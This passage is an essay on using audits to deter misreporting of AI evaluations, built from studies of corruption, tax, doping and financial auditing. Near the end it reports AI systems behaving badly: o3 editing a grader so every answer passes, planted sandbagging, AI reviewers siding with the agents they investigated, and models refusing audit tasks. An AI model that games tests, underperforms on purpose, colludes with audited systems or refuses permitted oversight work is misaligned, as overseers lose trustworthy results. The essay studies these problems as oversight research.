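In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages in Java that were each about to build a road with a government grant. The average project cost about $8,900. Normally, a village had a 4% chance of an audit by the central government's audit agency. Olken chose 283 villages at random to see how their officials behaved when an audit was certain. These villages heard about the audit after receiving their budgets but before buying any materials.

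To find out how much money had gone missing, engineers dug holes in each finished road and measured the sand, rock and gravel. Surveyors asked local suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken then compared the road's estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Some material always gets lost in construction, so his team also built four short roads from known amounts of material to see how much would appear to be missing if nothing had been stolen.

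In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of the spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit with certainty. The reduction is between 8 and 9 percentage points in most versions of the analysis, but in one it is 4.8 points and not statistically significant.

This is unusually good evidence of deterrence because the engineers measured the roads before the final audits took place. Auditors had visited one village in each subdistrict during construction to show that the threat was real, but those villages did not differ significantly from the ones still waiting for their only audit. Officials therefore seem to have stolen less because they expected an audit, not because auditors had already corrected them.

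However, officials seem to have changed what they did more than what they reported. A village had to account for its whole grant, so the reported total was fixed. The gap appears to have narrowed because villages put more materials and paid labour into the roads, although this breakdown isn't statistically significant. The equivalent for an AI developer would be running a test more carefully because an auditor will see the logs. That could improve a system card as much as stopping someone from changing a number in it.

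Almost a fifth of the money was still missing when an audit was certain, because the audits often didn't prove theft. The auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of the villages, but most of the problems were procedural. Half of the villages had not kept their daily expenses ledger properly, and 17% had too few receipts. A missing receipt is suspicious but doesn't prove theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. In terms of the deterrence condition, the audit probability was 1 but the detection rate was much lower.

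The main sanction was embarrassment, since the auditors read out their findings at a public meeting. Village heads who faced re-election within two years had more to lose from this. The estimates suggest that making an audit certain cut missing spending to about 6% in their villages.

### What the auditors didn't check

The Indonesian auditors checked the accounts and the road, but not who had been hired. Relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to do paid work on the road in the audited villages than in the other villages, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely. These effects are large, given that only about 30% of households had anyone working on the project.

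Olken suggests that officials were replacing theft with favouritism, which the auditors wouldn't notice. A more innocent explanation is that officials worried about the audit hired people they trusted to work hard. But villagers with many other social ties didn't get the same boost, and officials' relatives were more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs. Olken considers this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

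AI developers could respond in a similar way. If auditors check the scores in system cards, a developer might move its more flattering claims into launch videos and interviews. Or it might report every score accurately but choose easier tests. An auditor who checked only whether the published numbers matched the logs would find nothing wrong, and might conclude that misreporting had fallen. It would be safer to let auditors check claims wherever the developer makes them and ask why it chose those tests.

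Olken also tried having ordinary villagers monitor the projects. His team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending, and in some villages added an anonymous comment form. More people came, but missing spending fell by only 2 or 3 points on average, which could have been chance. In villages with comment forms, it fell by 5 to 9 points when schools distributed them but didn't fall at all when neighbourhood heads did. Perhaps the heads gave the forms to their friends. The same problem could arise if an AI auditor let a developer's managers choose which employees it interviewed.

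### Taxpayers in Denmark

An audit can reduce misreporting only where people are able to misreport. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent randomly chosen people from both halves letters threatening an audit.

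The original audits found substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer had reported, but almost none on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had also reported to the tax authority. Both the earlier audits and the threatening letters led people to declare more of their self-reported income. Neither affected third-party-reported income, which people already declared almost in full. Many Danes may therefore pay their taxes because they have little chance to cheat, whether or not they would like to.

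AI evaluations mostly resemble self-reported income. Reuel and colleagues found that nearly all published scores come from a single party. If the Danish pattern holds, there is therefore plenty of misreporting for the threat of an audit to deter. But the results also suggest that it may be better than auditing to have an outside tester run the evaluation and publish the score, because the developer would then have no opportunity to change it.

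Third-party reporting wouldn't stop every kind of misreporting, though. LMArena published Llama 4's rating itself, but Meta released a different version from the one LMArena had rated. An employer knows whose wages it is reporting, but an outside tester may not know whether it has the model that customers will get.

### Municipalities in Brazil

Brazil's federal government chooses municipalities by lottery and audits their spending of federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, used this lottery to study how an audit affects later corruption. Their data cover 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, according to IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, so almost 300 audits were repeat visits. Because the lottery determined which municipalities were audited and when, those with a past audit should otherwise be similar to those without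 one.

In Brazil, where a lottery chose which municipalities to audit, a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely. The 8% is only the extra effect of having already been audited. Every eligible municipality knew that the lottery might choose it next, and if that knowledge made all of them more honest, comparing one municipality with another wouldn't show it. The 8% therefore can't be compared directly with the result from Indonesia, where the threat of an audit cut missing spending by about 30%.

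An audit could reduce later corruption in several ways. Voters might replace a corrupt mayor with an honest one, which isn't deterrence. A mayor might also behave better to avoid losing the next election or being prosecuted. To separate these effects, Avis and colleagues fitted a model of how mayors and voters behave to the data. In the published version, *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption* (2018), they conclude that most of the reduction came from mayors expecting worse consequences other than losing votes. Fear of legal trouble is consistent with this conclusion and with the rise in legal action. But the lottery supports only the overall 8% reduction, and the estimate of how much each effect contributed depends on the model's assumptions.

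In Denmark and Brazil, and perhaps in Gujarat, going through one audit seems to have made people take the next one more seriously. If AI developers react the same way, a regulator with a small budget could do some good by auditing every major developer once, early on. The effect might fade if no second audit followed.

### A few large companies

These studies involved many more organisations than there are leading AI developers, and most had a clearer standard for judging whether a report was correct than AI evaluations have.

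| Setting | Whose conduct was at issue | How many | What auditors compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat | Audit firms | 42 in the first year | A second reading of the same pollutant |
| Indonesia | Village officials | 608 villages | The accounts and the finished road |
| Denmark | Taxpayers | Over 40,000 | Tax law |
| Brazil | Municipal governments | 1,949 | Rules on federal money |
| AI evaluations | Developers | A handful of leading ones | Often a matter of judgment |

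An average over hundreds of villages is a poor guide to what one company will do. A developer with good lawyers and billions of dollars at stake may respond to an audit much more cleverly than a village head, or may decide it can tolerate being caught. Regulators can close one factory among thousands more easily than they can shut down a company that millions of people use every day.

On the other hand, there are so few developers that a regulator could audit all of them. Olken pointed out that an audit probability of 50% or even 25% might have achieved most of the benefit at much lower cost, but he tested only 4% and 100%, so nobody knows. An AI regulator wouldn't need to know if it checked every system card, since there are perhaps 50 a year.

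An audit of AI evaluations could also re-measure 20% of the results, as Gujarat did with its readings. Suppose a developer has inflated five of the results in one card. If auditors pick one card in five at random and rerun everything in it, they have a 20% chance of choosing the card with the inflated results. If they rerun a random fifth of the results in every card, they have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of picking at least one of the five, for about the same amount of work. The advantage disappears if the developer has inflated only one result.

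Another difficulty is that few organisations have the skill to audit a frontier developer, so the same auditors will probably keep returning to the same developer. Olken warned that village officials might find it easier to bribe auditors who kept coming back, and he suggested rotating auditors often. In AI audits, outright bribery seems less likely than auditors becoming reluctant to upset the developer.

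### Results that are hard to re-measure

AI evaluations are easier to recheck than pollution in one respect. The backcheckers in Gujarat had to come soon after the auditors because wastewater changes from day to day. A saved copy of a model doesn't change, so an auditor can repeat a test years later if the developer keeps that copy, the test questions and the software that ran them.

But the Gujarat backcheckers used the same standard equipment and procedures as the auditors, while every AI developer has its own testing software. An auditor who gets a lower score than the developer reported, as Epoch AI did with o3, may have found an inflated result or given the model worse tools.

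Olken's four test roads suggest a way to measure how much honest results usually differ. Before accusing anyone, auditors could ask a few teams to run evaluations under close observation, with every setting recorded, and then have outsiders repeat them. If honest reruns of a hacking test usually landed within 5 points of the original, a gap of 15 points would deserve an explanation.

The Gujarat auditors often reported readings just below the limit, a pattern that was visible because there were hundreds of readings to plot. This warning sign is harder to use for AI evaluations. An AI developer may report only one or two results a year near a safety threshold, such as Anthropic's August estimate of its research speed-up, and a single result just under a threshold is very weak evidence of misreporting.

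### No settled standard

A reading of 160 milligrams is over a limit of 150, but no instrument can determine whether a model's risk is "low". The Gujarat results therefore apply best to scores that an auditor can recompute, and hardly at all to the overall judgments in a risk report.

For those judgments, the Indonesian audits are probably a better guide. Auditors who can't prove the main charge will report what they can prove, which is mostly bad paperwork. An AI auditor might find that a developer kept no record of why it dropped a test, or skipped a step that its own framework required. Such findings can embarrass a company and might improve its habits, but auditors in Indonesia reported many of them and almost a fifth of the money still went missing.

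### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A developer that tests its own model acts as both the factory and the audit firm, so two of the changes in Gujarat have no equivalent. Nobody can assign the developer a different model to test, and a flat fee wouldn't stop it from caring how its own product scores. Only the backchecks and the rewards for accuracy would carry over, and the experiment doesn't show how well those work without the other changes.

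All of these measures could apply to outside auditors, however. The Illinois law lets developers choose and pay their own auditors, as factories in Gujarat did under the system that failed. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, an auditor who wants next year's contract can feel pressure to be lenient. Gujarat's auditors could also lose their certificates for dishonesty, but that didn't keep them honest, which is a bad sign for the proposed federal licences.

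AI auditors may have more of a reputation to protect than the cheap audit firms of Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have better incentives in a market with only a few firms, but say recent American history shows this isn't enough. They cite research on a credit rating agency, where an internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team closer to the business side.

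Illinois could instead pick auditors at random from an approved list and pay them from a fund that all large developers contribute to. The new system in Gujarat cost roughly $1,300 more per factory, including the factories' spending on cleaner equipment, and brought estimated benefits of $7,300, though the researchers call these figures far from definitive. Auditors would need months to learn how an AI developer's systems work, so it would make sense to assign each one for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complicated financial audits. Someone else would then have to recheck a sample of the auditors' work. In Gujarat, engineering colleges did the rechecking. They were not allowed to audit those factories themselves, so they had no customers among the factories to please.

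## Does the threat still work when the audit comes years later?

The backcheckers in Gujarat usually came within a couple of weeks, whereas an auditor might not open an AI developer's files until three years after a release. Developers give less weight to a penalty that far off, and the people who wrote the report may have left by then. But a later auditor may also find more, because testing tools improve and later events suggest where to look. Disclosure gets easier too. A former employee no longer has to please the manager who dropped a test, and a training method that was a trade secret in 2026 may be common knowledge by 2029, which leaves less excuse for redacting it.

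Delaying the audit strengthens the deterrent only if the gap between the detection rate and the false accusation rate grows fast enough to outweigh discounting. If the yearly discount factor δ is 0.9, the gap has to grow by 11% a year to offset discounting. For a manager who also has a one in five chance of leaving each year, it has to grow by 39% a year.

Suppose an immediate audit would find 40% of misstatements, better tools add 10 percentage points a year up to a ceiling of 90%, and the false accusation rate stays at 5%. If auditors examine every report, each dollar of sanction offsets this much gain from misreporting:

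| Delay | Detection rate | For the company | For the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 35 cents | 35 cents |
| 1 year | 50% | 41 cents | 32 cents |
| 3 years | 70% | 47 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 years | 90% | 50 cents | 16 cents |
| 7 years | 90% | 41 cents | 9 cents |

On these invented figures, an audit after five years deters the company most, but any delay makes the manager more willing to misreport. To deter both, an auditor could check a report immediately and again later, roughly as the Olympics handle doping.

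### Stored samples at the Olympics

Laboratories test athletes' urine and blood during the Games, and since Athens 2004 the International Olympic Committee has kept the samples so that they can be retested when methods improve, according to its *Olympic Games Re-Analysis Programme*. The time limit was eight years for samples from London 2012 and is ten for those collected from 2015 onwards. Under the rule quoted in *Prosecuting historic doping*, officials must notify the athlete, or make a reasonable attempt to, within ten years of the alleged violation. If they do neither, the athlete has a complete defence.

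The retests used new equipment to look for substances that were already banned in 2012, according to *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022) by the International Testing Agency, the independent body that now runs the programme. The agency retested only some samples, chosen according to the doping risk in each sport and country, tips from investigations and the condition of the sample. An AI auditor in 2030 could sensibly do likewise, using the newest tools to find out what a developer's evidence showed in 2026 without blaming the developer for skipping a test that hadn't been invented.

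The retests caught far more athletes than the original tests had. Most of the counts below come from *Institutional initiatives of the International Olympic Committee’s anti-doping policies*, a German history of the subject.

| Games | Samples | Positives at the Games | Samples retested | Positives in retests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing 2008 | 4,800 | 6 | 1,053 | 54 |
| London 2012 | 5,000 | 7 | 2,727 | 73 |
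| Rio 2016 | 4,882 | 6 | No final figure | At least 10 |

Sources disagree about the number of Beijing cases. German Sport University Cologne's *IOC* page lists 65 that the IOC's disciplinary commission had handled by August 2017. On either count, the retests found about ten times as many dopers as the tests during the Games, in both Beijing and London. Athletes lost 31 medals in the London cases.

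Most of the London cases came from one new test for *long-term metabolites*, traces of steroids that stay in the body after the better-known traces have gone. *Doping practices in international weightlifting* describes how weightlifters had stopped taking steroids early enough for the known traces to clear before the 2008 and 2012 Games, which let them pass the tests used at the time. The new test doubled the detection window for some steroids, and retests of the two Games exposed 61 violations in weightlifting, 34 of them by medallists.

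Late detection couldn't undo everything, though. In January 2026, AP's *Medalist among 7 athletes caught doping in fresh tests* reported that the sprinter Ivet Lalova had tested positive in a retest of a sample from the Rio Olympics. Lalova had reached the 200 metres final there, taking the place of Ella Nelson, the fastest runner who didn't qualify. It was the only Olympic event of Nelson's career. A correction in 2030 would similarly come too late for a customer who chose an AI model in 2026 because of an inflated score.

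### Did storing the samples deter anyone?

The 73 London athletes weren't deterred, although the IOC had been storing samples for eight years by then. They probably expected a detection rate well below the true one. The IOC (2017) says that early retests of Beijing samples in 2009 and London samples in 2015 led to only six sanctions in total, and the big wave of sanctions came in 2016. An athlete deciding whether to dope in early 2012 would have heard of a few retest cases at most, and couldn't have known that a much better steroid test was coming.

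Rio looks more encouraging. Athletes there competed just after the 2016 wave of cases, and the ITA had found only ten retest positives by January 2026. ITA (2026) announced one more in March. But Dopinglist's *Re-analysis program for the Olympic Games Rio 2016 is launched* notes that the Rio laboratory already had the better steroid test during the Games, so there was less left for the retests to detect. Russia had also accounted for 21 of the 73 London cases, and its weightlifters and nearly all its track and field athletes were barred from Rio. Some athletes may well have stopped doping because they feared a retest, but others may have feared the tests during the Games or switched to drugs that no laboratory can yet detect.

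Counting positive tests can't settle this, so researchers have tried to estimate how many athletes dope. In some surveys, a random device decides whether each person answers the question about doping or a harmless one. A "yes" incriminates nobody, but the researchers can work out the overall share because they know the odds. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) pooled 34 such studies. Among competitive athletes in samples that covered several sports, 22.6% admitted to having doped at some time, whereas only about 1% of official tests come back positive.

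Estimates of how many athletes dope vary a lot with the method. According to *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*, one survey estimated that 43.6% of athletes at the 2011 World Athletics Championships had doped in the previous year, while 0.5% of tests there were positive. *Hidden figures* reports that a different survey method gave a much lower figure for the same event, close to what blood samples suggested.

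Those blood samples allow a rare comparison over time. In 2011, World Athletics adopted the *biological passport*, a running record of each athlete's blood values that can expose doping through unusual changes even if no test finds the drug. Faiss, Saugy and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes*, expected blood doping to fall as a result. They estimated that 18% of endurance athletes were blood doping at the 2011 championships and 15% at the 2013 championships. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the passport may have deterred a few percent of athletes or none. Two years is also a short time for athletes to learn how well a new system catches doping.

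This evidence shows that many athletes still dope despite the threat of later detection. Nobody has comparable figures for doping without stored samples, so we don't know how many more athletes would dope if laboratories threw the samples away.

### What athletes think of a delayed threat

Another approach is to ask the people the threat is meant to deter. Westmattelmann, Dreiskämper and colleagues (2018), in *Perception of the Current Anti-doping Regime*, asked 146 top German cyclists and track and field athletes to rate anti-doping measures from 1 to 5. More retesting of stored samples scored 3.7, below better laboratory methods (4.3) and longer bans (4.0) but above bigger fines (3.2). The paper also cites a 2012 study in which the prospect of detection years later had only half the deterrent effect of prompt detection. A 10% yearly discount would halve the weight of a sanction in about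 six and a half years, so people needn't be especially short-sighted to respond this way.

*The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior* (Westmattelmann, Sprenger and colleagues, 2025), a simulation study, suggests an even weaker effect. In the simulation, 40% of athletes weighed the pros and cons of doping, and the rest followed their peers, obeyed the rules or doped by mistake. Ordinary tests caught 20% of the dopers they sampled. Retests caught more the longer the samples had been stored, up to 40%. According to the paper's regression formulas, moving from the lightest retesting programme to the heaviest raises the share of athletes caught from about 0.4% to 2.2%, but lowers the share who dope by only about 1.5 percentage points.

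The simulated athletes behave as their programmers assumed they would, and nobody has checked the results against real behaviour. Longer storage did more to prevent doping than retesting more samples, though retesting did more to catch it. So in the simulation, the growing chance of detection outweighed the delay, although each extra year of storage added less than the one before.

Goetsch and Salzmann (2018), in *The Role of Ex Post Audits in Doping Enforcement*, reach a similar conclusion using a mathematical model in which an agency divides its budget between storing samples and retesting them. Storage reduces doping, and one particular mix of the two reduces it most. Retesting too soon adds little because the agency's methods have barely improved, while waiting too long leaves less money for retests because of storage costs. This trade-off should matter less for AI evaluations, because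 text logs cost far less to keep than frozen urine. Saved models take up more space than logs but don't need refrigeration.

Sports testers have also found a way to reduce the harm from delay. ITA (2023) split the Rio retests into two phases. It began with athletes who were still competing, and so had careers to lose, in order to have their results before the Paris Games. AI auditors could likewise start with old reports whose authors still work at the company, or whose models are still on sale.

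### When another firm takes over the audit

In financial auditing, the later reviewer is often a competitor. A company's closing figures for one year are its opening figures for the next, so an accounting firm that takes over an audit needs to know whether its predecessor got them right, and will usually ask to see the old firm's working papers. If it finds a mistake, it has good reason to report it, since it could be blamed for leaving it in the accounts.

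Supporters of mandatory rotation argue that an auditor who knows when a rival will take over has a reason to be careful now. The EU generally makes listed companies change their audit firm after ten years, although countries can allow longer. American law lets the firm stay but requires a new lead partner every five years.

Dopuch, King and Schwartz (2001) tested auditor rotation in a laboratory, with volunteers playing the auditors. Auditors who were required to rotate were less willing to slant their reports in management's favour. But rotation also took away the future fees an auditor could earn by pleasing a client, and that alone could explain the result.

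The most relevant real-world evidence comes from China, where Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) had data on the corrections that auditors required before companies published their accounts. These corrections were more frequent in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation, which is what we'd expect if partners fix problems before a colleague takes over the audit. They were also more frequent in the new partner's first year, which suggests that a new partner catches more errors. In Italy, which limited audit firms to nine years with a client, Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016) similarly found that firms were more conservative in their last three years.

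Again there is another possible explanation, which is that an auditor in its final term can't win reappointment by being lenient. If auditors are stricter in that term because they fear what a successor will find, an AI regulator could keep the same auditor for years and have someone else recheck a few of its old conclusions. If the reason is instead that they are about to lose the client anyway, the regulator would have to replace the auditor.

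A drawback of replacing auditors is that the new one doesn't know the company. Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002) found that American companies had lower-quality accounts in the first two or three years with a new audit firm, and no decline in quality after a long relationship. Most of those companies had changed firms by choice, though, and a company with something to hide may be more likely to switch. When the US General Accounting Office surveyed large accounting firms in 2003, nearly all expected the first year of an audit under mandatory rotation to cost over 20% more than later years.

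This cost would probably be higher in AI. There are also so few qualified auditors that two rivals might expect to review each other's work and tacitly agree to be lenient. I think a developer could get part of the benefit more cheaply by handing each set of tests to a different internal team every couple of years. The old team would know that the new one would notice if it couldn't reproduce last year's score.

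### Journals that require data and code

Many economics journals require authors to post their data and code, so anyone can check a published result for years afterwards. The main worry is *p-hacking*, trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. If a treatment has no effect and a researcher tries ten independent analyses, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% threshold. Reporting only a passing analysis is much like publishing only the best of ten test runs.

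Brodeur, Cook and Neisser (2024), in *p-Hacking, Data type and Data-Sharing Policy*, examined 38,876 test statistics from 1,106 articles that leading economics journals published between 2002 and 2020. Data-sharing rules made authors provide more data, but didn't reduce p-hacking or *publication bias*, journals' tendency to publish significant results and leave out the rest. Articles based on administrative records that are hard for outsiders to obtain showed no more p-hacking than articles based on easily available data. If fear of a recheck deterred economists from p-hacking, we would expect more of it among those whose data are hard to check.

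Journals didn't adopt these rules at random, so the comparison is less reliable than the experiments in Gujarat or Indonesia. There are still good reasons to believe it, one being that hardly anybody makes the check. Reanalysing a stranger's paper takes weeks and does little for a career. Suppose 2% of articles get a careful reanalysis, and one in five of those reanalyses would expose selective reporting. The author's chance of exposure is then 0.4%. The sanction is usually an awkward exchange of comments in a journal, but it would have to be 250 times the gain to deter anyone, even ignoring delay.

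The posted files also tend to contain only the final analysis. A reader who runs the code gets the published number but learns nothing about any analyses the author tried and dropped. Staff at the American Economic Association's journals have run authors' code before publication since 2019, which catches broken code and typing errors but would miss p-hacking for the same reason. Similarly, a developer could post the complete log of its best run, and outsiders who checked it would confirm the score without seeing the other runs.

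The *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking* required authors to provide data and code, but for a while they could publish without posting working files, evidently because nobody checked. McCullough, McGeary and Harrison (2006) went through the journal's archive and could replicate fewer than 15 of more than 150 empirical articles. Most authors had not met the requirement at all.

### Auditors with better AI tools

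The shortage of readers would matter much less if AI did the reading. Suppose a release leaves behind 200,000 pages of run logs, drafts and staff messages. At 50 pages an hour, one person would need 4,000 hours, or about two working years, to read them. A later auditor with capable AI tools might process them in days, compare every run with every published figure, and find the nine discarded runs or the fourth hacking test.

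A developer also has to hide misreporting from tools that don't exist yet. The weightlifters timed their doses to beat the tests they knew about, but their samples stayed frozen while the tests improved. An engineer in 2026 might delete an embarrassing message and rename a run, which could well satisfy a human auditor in 2027. It would be much harder to make computing bills, timestamps and thousands of colleagues' messages all agree with the false account, and an automated auditor in 2031 could check them all. Old records can lead to punishment in sport, too. In November 2026 the ITA reported sanctions against four Russian rowers based on an investigation and a laboratory's database.

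The steroid test worked because the traces were in the urine, but no tool can analyze a run that nobody logged. Westmattelmann and colleagues note that machine learning already helps flag suspicious blood profiles and performances in sport, but that it depends heavily on data quality and should supplement expert judgment.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose 10 of the 200,000 pages contain evidence of misreporting, and the tool finds all of them but also wrongly flags one innocent page in a thousand. The auditor then gets about 210 flagged pages, of which about 200 are innocent. Experts would have to check each one, or the false accusation rate would rise sharply. At two hours a page, this would take about 420 hours, which is still about a tenth of the time needed to read everything.

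Access may be harder to get than the technology. Illinois lets developers stop auditors from copying documents, so the AI tool might have to run on the developer's own computers. The most capable tools will probably come from the companies under audit. An auditor would be reluctant to use a developer's own model to investigate it, and the developer would be reluctant to let a competitor's model read its trade secrets.

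Developers have excellent reason to expect that the tools for such audits will exist. The London athletes couldn't have predicted the new steroid test, but AI developers are themselves making AI better at reading and reasoning, and they tell investors how fast it is improving. They can hardly assume that an auditor in 2030 will be as slow as one today.

They have much less reason to expect that anyone will use the tools on their old files. None of the laws described earlier schedules a later review of those files. Economists are in much the same position with their posted data, and that doesn't seem to have changed how they report results. AI makes the records less work to read, which should make an audit somewhat more likely, but someone still has to obtain them and want to know what they contain.

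A regulator or funder could change this by publicly committing now to reread the files behind a random sample of 2026 reports in 2029, and again in 2031, with the best tools available at the time. The IOC did something comparable before the Tokyo Games, when it approved up to $5 million for long-term storage of pre-Games samples. The announcement would come too late to deter misstatements in reports that are already out, but it would give developers a reason to correct them, provided that owning up early left them better off than waiting for the auditor.

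## How often would a later auditor find a misstatement?

The examples so far assume that an audit finds 40% or 80% of misstatements. No known study has measured the real rate for AI evaluations, because that would take a large set of published results whose errors were already known. The nearest evidence comes from accounting and from recent tests of how well people and AI models spot cheating in evaluation logs.

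### What outsiders can check

An auditor with no access to a developer's files can work only from what the developer has published. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined whether a reader could validate 61 claims, taken from 16 public documents by 12 model developers, using only the information released with each claim. On a six-field rubric for reproducibility, only 21% of them, about 13 claims, were directly verifiable. The rest mostly failed because the wording was ambiguous, the description of the test was incomplete, or readers had no access to something the evaluation depended on. For instance, an auditor cannot test a claim that a model is "highly resistant to misuse" unless the developer defines the phrase, or check a score on a private set of questions without seeing the questions.

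Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept. With 61 claims, the true figure could be anywhere from 13% to 33% even if they had been a random sample. A claim that nobody can verify may also be true. Still, the result suggests that if misstatements were spread evenly over all claims, a flawless auditor working from public documents could settle at most about a fifth of them. The real share is probably lower, since a developer that wanted to mislead people would do it where they couldn't check.

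### When Arthur Andersen's clients changed auditors

Financial auditors do see the files, but nobody can count the frauds they miss by looking only at the frauds they find. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) gets around this problem by studying the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. Andersen had audited Enron, an energy company whose accounting fraud came to light in late 2001. After American prosecutors indicted Andersen in 2002, the firm fell apart and all its clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors had the usual reason to report a predecessor's mistakes, and investors were also watching these companies closely.

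The economists compared companies whose accounts Andersen had signed in 2001 with companies that used other auditors. They counted only frauds that began before November 30, 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. On their main measure, these frauds were found about three times as often among Andersen's former clients.

Suppose the same share φ of companies in both groups was committing fraud. Normal scrutiny exposes a fraction d of frauds, so a share d × φ of the other companies gets caught. The extra scrutiny exposes a larger fraction, D, so a share D × φ of Andersen's former clients gets caught. Dividing the first share by the second cancels the unknown φ and leaves d/D, which is about one third. Since D can't be more than 1, d can't be more than about a third. If the extra scrutiny found only 80% of frauds, the normal detection rate would be about 27%. This is why Dyck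 and colleagues call their estimate of undetected fraud a lower bound. They also estimate that 10% of large listed companies are committing securities fraud in an average year.

But φ cancels only if fraud was equally common in both groups, and Andersen, which audited Enron, may have had more fraudulent clients than most auditors. If fraud was 1.5 times as common among Andersen's clients, the same data would imply a detection rate of one half. Dyck and colleagues found that their results held up when they allowed for differences such as industry and region. The estimated detection rate varied more with the definition of fraud. It was 29% for securities fraud that auditors had exposed, 34% for accounting restatements, 47% for securities fraud in general and 52% for cases that led to an SEC enforcement release.

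*A Bayesian partial identification approach to inferring the prevalence of accounting misconduct* (2014) calls the Andersen study a clever natural experiment, but argues that the data on misconduct can only partly determine how common it is. The rest of any estimate comes from assumptions about how likely detection is. An earlier version of the Andersen study estimated that about 5% to 15% of companies were committing fraud.

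The figure of one third could be a reason for pessimism about AI, since most frauds seem to escape notice even though accountants have agreed standards, legal access to the books and a century of practice. However, one third is the rate under normal conditions, when the existing auditor returns each year and nobody is especially suspicious. A later audit by a new team looking for old errors is more like what happened to Andersen's clients, where detection was about three times as likely.

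### How well reviewers read evaluation logs

An AI evaluation usually leaves a transcript, a step-by-step record of what the model wrote and did. Researchers have measured how well reviewers can spot two kinds of misconduct by the model in transcripts. One is *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test without doing the task. The other is *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. A developer that fails to notice either has made an honest mistake, but a developer that knows a score came from reward hacking and publishes it as a measure of ability is misreporting. An auditor would have to read the same transcripts to catch this.

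METR (2025) released 10,919 transcripts, of which its staff and contractors had read 2,690. It then asked AI models to identify the transcripts that showed problem behavior, such as reward hacking or sandbagging. At a threshold where the models wrongly flagged 5% of transcripts without such behavior, the best models caught 80% to 90% of those with it. The models needed to see the tested model's private reasoning to detect sandbagging, but seeing it made little difference for reward hacking. This is probably because a hack has to appear in the code, whereas a model that is holding back may just give a poor answer. METR adds that some sandbagging is probably impossible to detect from transcripts at all.

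*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same 5% false alarm rate, the strongest model caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to do the job. In one of the easy cases, OpenAI's o3 had to build a program that solves programming-contest problems. It noticed that it shared a software library with the grader and edited the scoring function so that every answer would pass. It explained the plan in its reasoning, and every AI reviewer flagged it.

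Records of whole research projects can be much harder to judge. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), human auditors were not significantly better than chance at telling sabotaged research from honest research.

The simple programs that label transcripts also make mistakes. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave models arithmetic problems and a calculator that sometimes returned a wrong answer. One program was supposed to record whether the model had checked the result. Its labels agreed only weakly with those of human reviewers, scoring 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The program looked for a second use of the calculator, but models often corrected the wrong number without one. The study also found that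 an identical rerun changed whether the answer was correct on 8% of one model's questions, so a single rerun is weak evidence here too.

METR has already had to rely on AI reviewers in a real investigation. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, METR had over a thousand very long transcripts to examine, which Semafor put at about 10,000 novels' worth of text. METR (2026) said that this forced it to delegate much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". It spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied. Some of the AI analysts came to share the point of view of the agents they were investigating. One failed to clearly identify an attacker's use of stolen credentials as malicious, and a second suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem.

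GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own models, often did this, according to METR's report, as quoted by Hall and Thompson. METR also warned that its methods were "not robust to the possibility that these agents were deceptive in their analysis". An auditor could reduce these risks by having models from different companies read the same files and having people read a random sample of the transcripts that the models had cleared.

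### Planted and natural cases

These detection rates are probably too optimistic for real audits, because most of the cases were planted. METR looked for natural examples of sandbagging in its existing transcripts and found none. It therefore instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag, then had another model remove references to those instructions from Sonnet's reasoning. METR says these examples are often obvious and a model could use subtler strategies.

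*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which tests reviewers on transcripts of AI agents doing research, had the same problem. It uses 41 transcripts with natural reward hacks and 128 with planted ones, because gathering enough natural examples of every type was impractical. With planted hacks, researchers at least know exactly what there is to find. An auditing regulator could also slip a few known errors into the files its auditors receive.

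Natural cases can be misleading as well. *Aligning Autoresearch* used GPT-5.6 Sol to find candidates, which people then checked. Any hack the model did not flag was left out of the collection, so reviewers could not be scored on whether they missed it. METR found its 103 natural reward hacks partly by looking for odd scores and searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack", which must also have favoured more obvious hacks.

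*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) used a better check. It studies models that reach correct answers to hard science questions by illegitimate shortcuts. Experts judged both solutions that an AI reviewer had flagged and solutions it had passed, without knowing which were which, so they could find shortcuts the reviewer had missed. In every subject, the refined AI judge had more missed shortcuts than false flags, so the published rates of shortcut-taking are more likely too low than too high.

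No one has tested reviewers on files from a developer that was trying to fool them. A model that cheats on a test usually has no chance to edit the logs afterwards, but a developer's staff might have three years to do so.

### How many accusations would be right

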